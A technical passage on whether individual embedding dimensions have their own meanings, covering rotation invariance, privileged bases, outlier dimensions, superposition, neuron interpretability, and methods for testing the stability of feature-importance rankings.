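As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For an embedding, an analyst could vary dimension 17 across its usual range for a few hundred sentences and record how the surrogate's output changes. This takes little compute and directly measures how the surrogate responds to that dimension. But if the other 383 dimensions stay fixed, the encoder will never produce many of the altered vectors, and the analyst still has to decide whether the surrogate's outputs for them matter.

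## Do single dimensions of an embedding have meanings of their own?

Ranking the dimensions of an embedding makes sense only if the dimensions are reasonable units. The columns of a census table are reasonable units because age and income are easier to interpret separately than as two mixtures of both. An encoder, however, could often store the same information along different axes without changing any search results. Whether a single dimension can have its own meaning therefore depends on whether something in the network's design or training singles out its axes.

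### The rotation argument

A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I. Multiplying vectors by such a matrix rotates them, possibly with a reflection. If an analyst multiplies every embedding by the same Q, the dot products don't change:

(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y.

Lengths don't change either, because a vector's squared length is its dot product with itself, so cosine similarities also stay the same. A search engine that compares embeddings by dot product or cosine similarity therefore returns the same documents in the same order. Many text encoders are trained only to raise the similarity of sentences that belong together and lower it for the rest, so the rotated embeddings would have the same training loss as the originals, although almost every coordinate is different.

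A two-dimensional example shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose the embeddings of 100 sentences fall on four points, and Q rotates them by 45 degrees, turning (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2).

| Sentences | Label | Original embedding | Rotated embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | emotional | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 25 | emotional | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 25 | neutral | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
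| 25 | neutral | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

In the original embedding, a tree needs only one split, on dimension 1. That split reduces the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0, so dimension 1 has an MDI of 0.5 and dimension 2 has 0. Calling dimension 1 "emotionality" would be correct.

In the rotated embedding, no single split separates the labels. A tree's best first split cuts off only one point. For example, the test "is dimension 1 above 0.7?" isolates 25 emotional sentences. The other 75 sentences (25 emotional, 50 neutral) still have an impurity of 0.44, so this split gives dimension 1 a score of 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.17. The tree then separates the remaining emotional sentences with a split on dimension 2, which gets a score of 0.33. Starting with dimension 2 works equally well and swaps the two scores. Over a large forest, both dimensions average about 0.25, and neither can be called the emotion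 dimension.

The rotation doesn't affect linear classifiers in this way. In the original embedding, the weights (1, 0) classify every sentence correctly. In the rotated one, the weights (0.71, 0.71) give every sentence the same score as before, so accuracy is still 100%. This works for any rotation Q, weights w and embedding x, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. "Emotionality" is still a direction in the rotated embedding, but it no longer lines up with a single dimension.

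With 384 dimensions, a random rotation spreads a concept much more thinly. A direction that lay along one axis before the rotation gets a weight of about 1/√384, or 0.05, on each new axis, and the largest weight is typically around 0.16. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, these weights are also the correlations between each dimension and the concept. The best dimension would then account for about 2.5% of the concept's variation. It would probably still rank first, and an analyst could read its highest-scoring sentences and think of a name for it.

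### Rotating the rest of the model to match

If another model takes the embeddings as input, its weights have to rotate with them. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves that rotating both together leaves every prediction unchanged in models that learn an embedding for each value of a categorical variable, such as a diagnosis code, and feed it to a linear layer. The training objective in the paper also penalizes the sums of the squared weights and squared embedding values, and rotation changes neither. The data therefore cannot determine the coordinates. Papageorgiou concludes that interpretation should focus on predictive performance and structural relationships instead of specific coordinate values.

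The argument also applies to word2vec, which learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Its predictions depend only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. The standard software trains them with plain gradient descent, which favors no axis either. This fits Bakowski's results on Hindi words, in which no single dimension stood out.

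Most current text encoders are transformers, and the argument also applies inside them. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that each layer reads from the stream and writes to it through full matrices. If we rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate, the network therefore computes the same function with different coordinates.

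The researchers did this to a language model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalization step with one that treats all directions alike. They multiplied every matrix that reads from the stream by a random rotation and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse. The average loss rose by a tiny fraction of its baseline of about 3.02, which was less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting values.

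### What can make an axis special

A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the network's architecture or training singles out, so that its axes differ from arbitrary directions. The clearest cause is a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating the input to a ReLU and undoing the rotation afterwards can therefore change the result.

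Such functions sit in the middle of a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the part of each layer that processes one token's vector at a time. A first matrix multiplies the vector, an elementwise function acts on each of the resulting numbers, and a second matrix converts them into an output that the layer adds to the residual stream. The middle units are called neurons. The architecture privileges the neurons' axes but not the axes of the output.

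In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neuron activations with coordinates of the MLP output as axes for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. They measured how many units of each kind the model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does" rather than "do". They scored every unit's influence on this choice, kept the highest-scoring units, and fixed the rest at their average values. Preserving the model's behaviour took about 100 times fewer neuron activations than MLP output coordinates. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly.

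Only one matrix multiplication lies between the neurons and the MLP output, so both hold closely related information. Arora and colleagues suggest that the elementwise function explains the difference. For embeddings this is a discouraging result, because the output of a typical text encoder resembles the second kind of vector more than the first. (An encoder that ends in an elementwise function such as tanh would be an exception.)

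Training can also favor particular axes, even when the loss is the same for all rotations. Most transformers learn with Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running estimate of the size of each parameter's gradient and divides the parameter's step by it. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 1). Adam's first step is the same size for both parameters, so it is proportional to (1, 1). If the coordinates are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again takes equal steps along both axes. In the original coordinates, this step is along (1, 0), so the direction Adam moves in depends on the coordinate system.

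*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) classifies optimizers by whether a rotation changes the path they follow in training. It does for Adam, RMSProp and Lion, but not for gradient descent or the newer optimizer Muon. In one experiment, Singh trained two copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head (the component that controls how much tokens influence each other). The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56% relative to their size.

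These results are about weight matrices that the model multiplies together. They show that the axes affect which solution Adam finds, but not whether that solution's axes line up with concepts. Singh notes that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, so even a concept that always ended up on some axis could be on dimension 17 after one training run and on dimension 202, with the opposite sign, after the next.

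Normalization singles out individual dimensions less than one might expect. Dividing a vector by its length treats all directions alike. Standard layer normalization also subtracts the average of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Only the learned factors single out individual dimensions, because the subtraction singles out the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1).

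Sparsity penalties have a more direct effect. A common one adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, which gives 1 for (1, 0) but 1.41 for the same vector rotated by 45 degrees. Training with this penalty therefore favours vectors that lie along the axes. Similarly, a surrogate logistic regression that penalizes squared weights fits the original and rotated embeddings equally well, but one that penalizes absolute weights generally doesn't.

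### Outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers showed that some coordinates of large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, large values should instead be spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues later counted the coordinates in their own 200-million-parameter model that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value while it processed 128 text sequences. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier dimensions out of 1,280.

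Elhage and colleagues also introduced kurtosis as a measure that doesn't need a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A sum of many concepts stored along random directions should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. A single large outlier can raise it far above that. For example, if 383 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 100. They measured values far above 3 in the model, and almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

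To find the cause of the outliers, they trained a model without the axis-dependent parts of layer normalization, but the outliers were still there. The rotated model had worked almost as well as the original, which is evidence against another possible cause, numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add large numbers to small ones, so keeping the two on separate coordinates might have helped.

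To rule out an effect of numerical precision during training, the researchers trained two more models with fixed rotations built in. In the first, all layers computed in one basis and the residual stream used another. The outliers appeared only in the layers' basis. In the second, every read from and write to the stream had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original, so transformers don't need special axes to work. This left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause, though the researchers said they had not shown this conclusively.

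Later work supports the suspicion. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing their running averages, and reports that this practically eliminates outliers in language models. A follow-up post to the study by Elhage and colleagues, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the reasoning by comparing Adam with plain gradient descent. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then undoes the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

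Outlier dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between embeddings. Suppose that in every 384-dimensional embedding one coordinate is 20, and the other 383 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated sentences then have a dot product of about 400 and squared lengths of about 783, so their cosine similarity is about 0.51. Without the outlier it would be close to zero. If the coordinate is 20 for some sentences and −20 for others, that coordinate alone largely determines whether two sentences count as similar.

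The splits of a tree-based surrogate, by contrast, depend only on the order of a dimension's values, so a dimension that ranges from −20 to 20 has no advantage over one that ranges from −1 to 1. If the outlier is unrelated to emotion, it will rank low for "emotionality" even though it dominates the results of a search engine that uses the same embedding. If its value never changes, it raises all similarities, but a tree cannot split on it.

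The evidence on outliers comes from vectors inside language models. Outliers in a text encoder's final embedding may be weaker or stronger, because the last normalization step can shrink some coordinates and enlarge others. Even where outliers show that the axes are privileged, they don't show what the axes mean, since an axis may stand out because of how the Adam optimizer scales its steps.

### More concepts than dimensions

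A rotation can give every concept its own axis only if there are no more concepts than dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

Three concepts can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The network detects a concept by taking the dot product of the embedding with the concept's direction and treating negative results as absence. A sentence that contains only A gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, so the reading is correct. If A and B occur together, their sum gives 0.5 for each and −1 for C, which is still correct, though the signal for A and B is weaker. If all three occur, the vectors cancel out. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

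Dimension 2 is then positive for B, negative for C and zero for A, while dimension 1 responds to all three concepts. Both dimensions are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. No rotation can change this, because there are three concepts and only two axes.

High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Among 10,000 random directions in 384 dimensions, two typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 in absolute value, and the largest among the roughly 50 million pairs is usually below 0.3. A network could therefore represent thousands of concepts as separate directions with little interference, provided that only a few are active at once. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks do this.

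### The 2026 case for neurons

For years, the best-known evidence for superposition was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Later work on language models seemed to confirm that neurons were hard to interpret. In a 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

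In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had started that project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata blamed architectural problems for the messy last layer of InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In versions with less room, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

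For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate based on Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to mix concepts developed step by step during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

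Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. This flexibility is a weakness, because an interpreter who may connect "iy" with "do it yourself" after the fact can easily find a name for any embedding dimension. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch.

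The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a test. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, but predicting the strength of activations token by token was harder. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

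The researchers also tested how much the model depends on weak activations. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this last test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for one token isn't simple, even if each neuron has a clear description.

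The post also found that routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens into groups. The test has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both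 cases.

This suggests that one can name a neuron more reliably from its output than from its top examples. This finding differs from Cammarata's 90%, since a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without adding both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

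### Why clean neurons don't make clean embedding dimensions

The findings on neurons in language models are about activations after an elementwise function, so they don't carry over directly to the coordinates of an embedding. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how a neuron affects the residual stream: it adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. If hₖ is the activation of neuron k and dₖ its fixed vector, the MLP's output is

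m = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_K d_K,

and coordinate 17 of the output is the sum of hₖdₖ,₁₇ over all K neurons. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and each neuron can write to all of them. The "John" neuron corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, while any one coordinate of the stream collects contributions from thousands of neurons. Every neuron could have a perfectly clear meaning without any coordinate having one.

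Shone and Dunlap also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. A direction that means "John" in one layer therefore means much the same in most others. This helps with interpreting directions, but it would be equally true if someone rotated the whole residual stream, so it isn't evidence that single dimensions have meanings of their own.

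A sentence encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 then averages the final vectors of all tokens. Rotating the vectors before averaging gives the same result as rotating their average, so averaging doesn't favor any axis. The embedding keeps any special axes that the last layer's vectors have, including any outlier dimensions.

Nested training is one method that deliberately gives the positions in a final embedding different roles. In Matryoshka training, named after the Russian dolls, the encoder learns to produce embeddings that remain useful when a program keeps only the first m coordinates. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, write the objective as a weighted sum of losses,

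c₁L(first m₁ coordinates) + c₂L(first m₂ coordinates) + …,

with sizes such as 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768. Many recent encoders use it, including Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma. A rotation that mixes coordinate 17 with coordinate 500 changes the shorter embeddings and generally increases their loss.

But a rotation that mixes only the first 64 coordinates doesn't change any dot product, either in the 64-dimensional embedding or in the longer ones. The same is true of rotations within coordinates 65 to 128, and so on. The objective thus separates blocks of dimensions but doesn't single out any axis within a block, so dimension 17 is only one of infinitely many directions in its block. If the first 64 dimensions of such an embedding rank highest, the ranking may reflect the embedding sizes used in training.

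The effect of Matryoshka training is also weaker than the name suggests. Takeshita and colleagues trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used it. The early dimensions of the Matryoshka versions varied much more across inputs, which suggests that they held more information. Yet when both versions were truncated, the ordinary embeddings almost always performed better until about 80% of the coordinates had been removed.

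Removing half of the coordinates should badly damage some tasks if each of a few concepts depends on its own dimension. If the information is instead spread out as it would be after a random rotation, the remaining coordinates are a representative sample. With 154 of 768 coordinates left, the cosine similarity of two embeddings would then typically be off by at most about 1/√154, or 0.08. Ordinary embeddings tolerate losing coordinates, which fits spread-out information better, although it could also happen if several dimensions carried copies of the same concept.

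Analysts can also choose axes from the data instead of using the network's. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the variances differ, these directions are unique up to their signs. Rotating the embeddings rotates the directions with them, so the coordinates along them stay the same, up to sign. The new coordinates are therefore not arbitrary, but the method doesn't give them a meaning.

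*On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (Raunak, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested single components of GloVe word vectors, an older kind of embedding, averaged into sentence vectors. One task was to identify a sentence's top-level grammatical structure from 20 options. All 300 dimensions together reached 68% accuracy, while single components averaged 6.7%, slightly better than the 5% expected from guessing. The best single component was among the 100 with the least variance. Grammatical information was spread over many components, and a component's variance didn't indicate how much of that information it held.

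Before ranking dimensions, analysts can check whether a particular encoder's axes stand out by measuring kurtosis, which doesn't require labels. They compute it across the coordinates of each embedding, average it over many sentences, and repeat the calculation after a random rotation. If both averages are close to 3, there is little sign that the axes are special, although Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis can also have a kurtosis of 3. A much higher value before the rotation can come from a few outliers or from differences in scale between the dimensions, as in Matryoshka embeddings, so analysts should standardize the dimensions, remove the outliers and compute it again. To find out whether a ranking for a particular label depends on the axes, they also have to retrain the surrogate on randomly rotated embeddings.

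## Does the ranking survive a rerun, a rotation or shuffled labels?

An analyst who has only the embeddings, the labels and the surrogate model can test a ranking by repeating the procedure with one thing changed, such as the random seed, the examples, the labels or the axes. How to interpret the results depends on how much information the dimensions share. If many sets of dimensions predict a label equally well, the ranking can change completely without any loss of accuracy.

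### Most dimensions are replaceable

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) removed a random half of the dimensions from the embeddings of six text encoders and tested the rest on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. The halved embeddings kept 95 to 98% of their classification performance. In retrieval, five encoders kept about 95% or more, while the sixth, Contriever, kept only 87%. Performance varied little across ten random choices of which half to remove.

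Correlations between dimensions don't seem to explain why random removal lowers performance only slightly, because further training that weakened the correlations did not make the embeddings more sensitive to removal. Outlier dimensions didn't explain it either. Takeshita and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and found many whose removal improved performance. In the encoder E5-large, this was true of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions on the classification datasets. They suggest that random removal does little damage because it takes out helpful and harmful dimensions together.

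However, removing any one dimension changed E5-large's average classification score of about 0.714 by a few ten-thousandths at most. At that scale, removing a dimension that makes no real difference is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the count of 430 doesn't show that 430 dimensions do harm. Removing whole groups gives better evidence. Retrieval with the encoder Sentence-T5 improved when the researchers removed only "harmful" dimensions and got worse quickly when they removed only "helpful" ones. Some of this gap would appear even among useless dimensions if the researchers used the same queries to pick and test them. No dimension in any encoder was harmful on all 13 retrieval datasets in this analysis, so a dimension's value depends on the task.

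Classification tolerates the loss of dimensions best. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few dimensions of several encoders' embeddings and found that keeping random ones gave similar results. With just 2 of its 3,584 dimensions, the encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification, slightly more than E5-large with all 1,024. Scores on retrieval and sentence similarity fell steadily as more dimensions were removed, because these tasks need many fine distinctions rather than the single one needed to label sentiment. Language models can also lose accuracy this way. When Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final internal vector of Llama 3.1 8B, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to about 1%.

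Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, trained BERT, an older text encoder with 768 dimensions, on eight language tasks and then let its final layer use only two or three of them. With the pair of dimensions that did best on validation data, accuracy on sentiment was 94.2%, compared with 94.8% for the full vector. Results were close to the full vector's on every task except MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI result fell from 83.2% to 75.1%.

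Fukuhata and Kano found good sets of three dimensions with little searching. In their smallest search, they tried only 75 of the roughly 75 million possible sets from BERT's 768 dimensions, and the five that did best on validation data classified 93 to 94% of the sentiment test sentences correctly. If five in 75 is typical, about five million sets would do this well. Training BERT on each task probably helped by copying the answer into much of the output vector. When they left BERT unchanged and trained only new layers on top, sentiment accuracy was 78.4%, so the figures don't carry over directly to general-purpose embeddings.

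A classifier that works well on the ten top-ranked dimensions is therefore weak evidence that these ten are special. Bakowski's ranking for Hindi words, in which no dimension stood out, is consistent with this. The ranking was still flat after Bakowski excluded the 50 words that the forest had misclassified most often and trained a new forest, which reached 95% accuracy, so a few difficult words don't explain the result.

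### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Statisticians call this situation the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the good models at once. They choose a class of models F, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in F whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. A model's reliance on a dimension is a ratio version of permutation importance:

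MR(f) = (loss of f after shuffling the dimension) / (loss of f before shuffling).

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means the model does not rely on the dimension, and an MR of 2 means shuffling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set.

Suppose dimensions 17 and 40 are identical, with a variance of 1, and emotionality ratings equal dimension 17 plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Every model of the form a·e₁₇ + (1 − a)·e₄₀, with a between 0 and 1, makes the same predictions and has a squared-error loss of 0.5. Shuffling dimension 17 raises the loss to 0.5 + 2a², so MR is 1 + 4a². MR for dimension 17 ranges from 1, when the model ignores it, to 5, when the model uses nothing else, and dimension 40 has the same range. If the analyst shuffles both together, MR is 5 for every model. The data determine how much a good model must rely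 on the pair, but not how it divides that reliance between the two dimensions.

A high lower bound is the valuable result because it means that every good model in the class relies on the dimension. For embeddings as redundant as those Takeshita and colleagues studied, most lower bounds are probably close to 1, the value that indicates no reliance.

The range is easier to define than to compute. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel models but describe neural networks as an open problem. Others have derived the range for random forests. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every near-optimal small tree and finds the minimum and maximum. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) estimates a distribution instead, because a range doesn't show which values are typical.

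### New seeds and new examples

A quick approximation is to train the surrogate 50 times with different random seeds and record how often each dimension ranks in the top ten. If the rankings were random, each of the 384 dimensions would make the top ten in about 2.6% of runs. *Local MDI+* (2025) uses a variant for explanations of single predictions. It trains five forests and counts the distinct features among their top choices. For five top-ten lists, the count would be 10 if they agreed perfectly and about 47 if the rankings were random.

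*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) turns such counts into a measure of "explanation hackability". The score is 1 minus the largest share of near-optimal models that place the same feature in their top k. If dimension 17 is in the top ten of 60% of the models and no other dimension is in the top ten of more, the score is 0.4. A score near 1 means that someone could support almost any claim about which features matter by choosing among equally good models.

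A ranking that is stable across seeds may show only that the training involved little randomness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that 50 XGBoost models gave identical rankings whatever the seed when the training used all rows and columns, because nothing in the training was random. A standard logistic regression behaves the same way. The seed does affect a random forest's ranking, but less as the number of trees grows.

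The remedy is to train each surrogate on a different random 80% of the examples. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, this made the rankings about as unstable as XGBoost's random sampling did. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse. It averaged 0.46 with different examples and 0.39 with XGBoost's sampling, so two models agreed on the order of roughly 70% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

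The analyst should also vary settings such as tree depth and the number of dimensions available at each split. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that earlier work on gene activity found that the choice of optimizer and penalty changes which genes a model selects, without a matching change in accuracy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found neural networks that performed almost identically but relied on different subsets of their inputs.

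If accuracy is steady across runs but the top ten keeps changing, the dimensions are probably substitutes for one another, and ranking clusters of them makes more sense. A dimension that makes the top ten in nearly every run is reliably useful to this kind of surrogate on this dataset. It may still have a near-copy that fits slightly worse in every sample and so never receives any importance.

### A retrained encoder

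Encoders also start from random weights, so dimension 17 after one training run need not correspond to dimension 17 after another, and comparing the two runs' rankings by index would be meaningless.

The analyst can instead run the same sentences through both encoders and match each top dimension to the new dimension with the highest absolute correlation, using half of the sentences to find the matches and the other half to check them. An absolute correlation near 1 in the second half suggests that both training runs produced the same dimension. If no single new dimension matches, but a weighted combination of them predicts the old dimension well, the new encoder represents the same direction but not as a single dimension.

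Bakowski repeated the Hindi experiments with a second word2vec model, trained on a different collection of about 350 million words, and compared the results by word. The lists of most frequently misclassified words had a Jaccard index (shared words divided by all distinct words) of about 0.43. Two lists of 20 words with that index share about 12, while two random lists of 20 from the 270 words would share one or two. The difficulty of particular words therefore carried over to a new encoder. The comparison didn't match dimensions between the two models, so it doesn't show whether the dimensions carried over.

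### Random and reversed rankings

An analyst can test whether a ranking separates useful dimensions from useless ones by training new surrogates on the top k dimensions, the bottom k and many random sets of k, then comparing them on held-out examples. The ranking itself must use only the training examples.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) ranked the columns of ordinary tables with a random forest, then trained boosted trees on the best or the worst of them. Removing the lower-ranked half of the columns hardly affected accuracy, and trees trained on that half alone did poorly. In these tables, low-ranked columns usually had little to contribute.

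The gap should be much smaller for embeddings, since a random half of the dimensions usually works almost as well as all of them. If the lowest-ranked half does too, a low rank doesn't mean that a dimension lacks information about the label. The test is more informative with a small k, such as ten, because nearly any half of the dimensions works well. In Bakowski's study, the first 50 dimensions did about as well as 50 random ones. Testing the 50 dimensions with the highest SHAP values as well would show whether the ranking improves on a random choice.

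The number of random sets also matters, because a random ranking would beat all of 20 random sets about once in 21 attempts.

### Shuffled labels

Another check keeps the embeddings as they are and shuffles the labels across the examples, so that any remaining relationship is accidental. The analyst trains the surrogate on the shuffled labels, records the highest importance score of any dimension, and repeats this, say, 999 times. If the real top dimension's score is s, then

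p = (1 + number of shuffled runs with a highest score of at least s) / 1,000.

Comparing a dimension's score s with the highest score in each run with shuffled labels, rather than with the same dimension's score in that run, accounts for the number of dimensions. The cardiovascular study by Yang and colleagues had fourteen texts and 768 dimensions, and such runs would have shown how high the highest-scoring dimension scores by chance.

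If trees grow until every group is pure, the MDI scores add up to the impurity at the top of the tree, which is 0.5 for two balanced labels. This total is the same for real and shuffled labels, so you can't use it to tell whether the forest has learned anything. Only how it is divided among the dimensions can differ. Permutation importance on held-out examples avoids this problem because it averages about zero when the labels are random.

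When examples are related, their labels must also be shuffled as a group. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests probes on sequences, where neighbouring labels depend on each other, so it moves each sequence's labels as a block. It used ten shuffles for each of three model seeds. On one task, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 24.2 to 24.3% accuracy, about the same as always guessing the most common label for each position (24.2%). Probes trained on the real labels reached 100%. Similarly, if a sentence-embedding dataset has several sentences from each document, all with the same label, the analyst should shuffle labels by document.

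This check is easy to pass. If the embedding contains any usable information about emotion, several dimensions will probably pass, including near-copies of one another. Failing is more informative, because it means luck alone could have produced the top score.

### Control tasks

A surrogate can also succeed by recognizing something other than the property in its label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech from ELMo, an older encoder that gives every word in a sentence its own vector. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it at every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, a probe can learn this control task by memorizing which vectors belong to which word, but not by using grammar.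 If the labels were fully shuffled, a word would have no consistent tag to memorize.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Large random forests with deep trees can also fit arbitrary labels, so their accuracy alone is weak evidence about what an embedding represents.

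Selectivity can also change comparisons between embeddings. The linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher because its vectors make the word itself easier to identify.

A sentence usually occurs only once in a dataset, so a control task for sentence embeddings has to assign random labels to groups of sentences. Suppose someone wrote 1,000 emotional and neutral sentences from 100 templates, such as "I can't believe that …". The analyst gives each template one random label and retrains the surrogate. If the surrogate predicts these labels for new sentences from the same templates, it can recognize templates, and it may also be using them to predict the real labels.

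*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal vector from a language model's written reasoning into another run will help the model answer correctly. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives each position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the vectors and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than the second control, by an average of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the template example, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among sentences that share a template.

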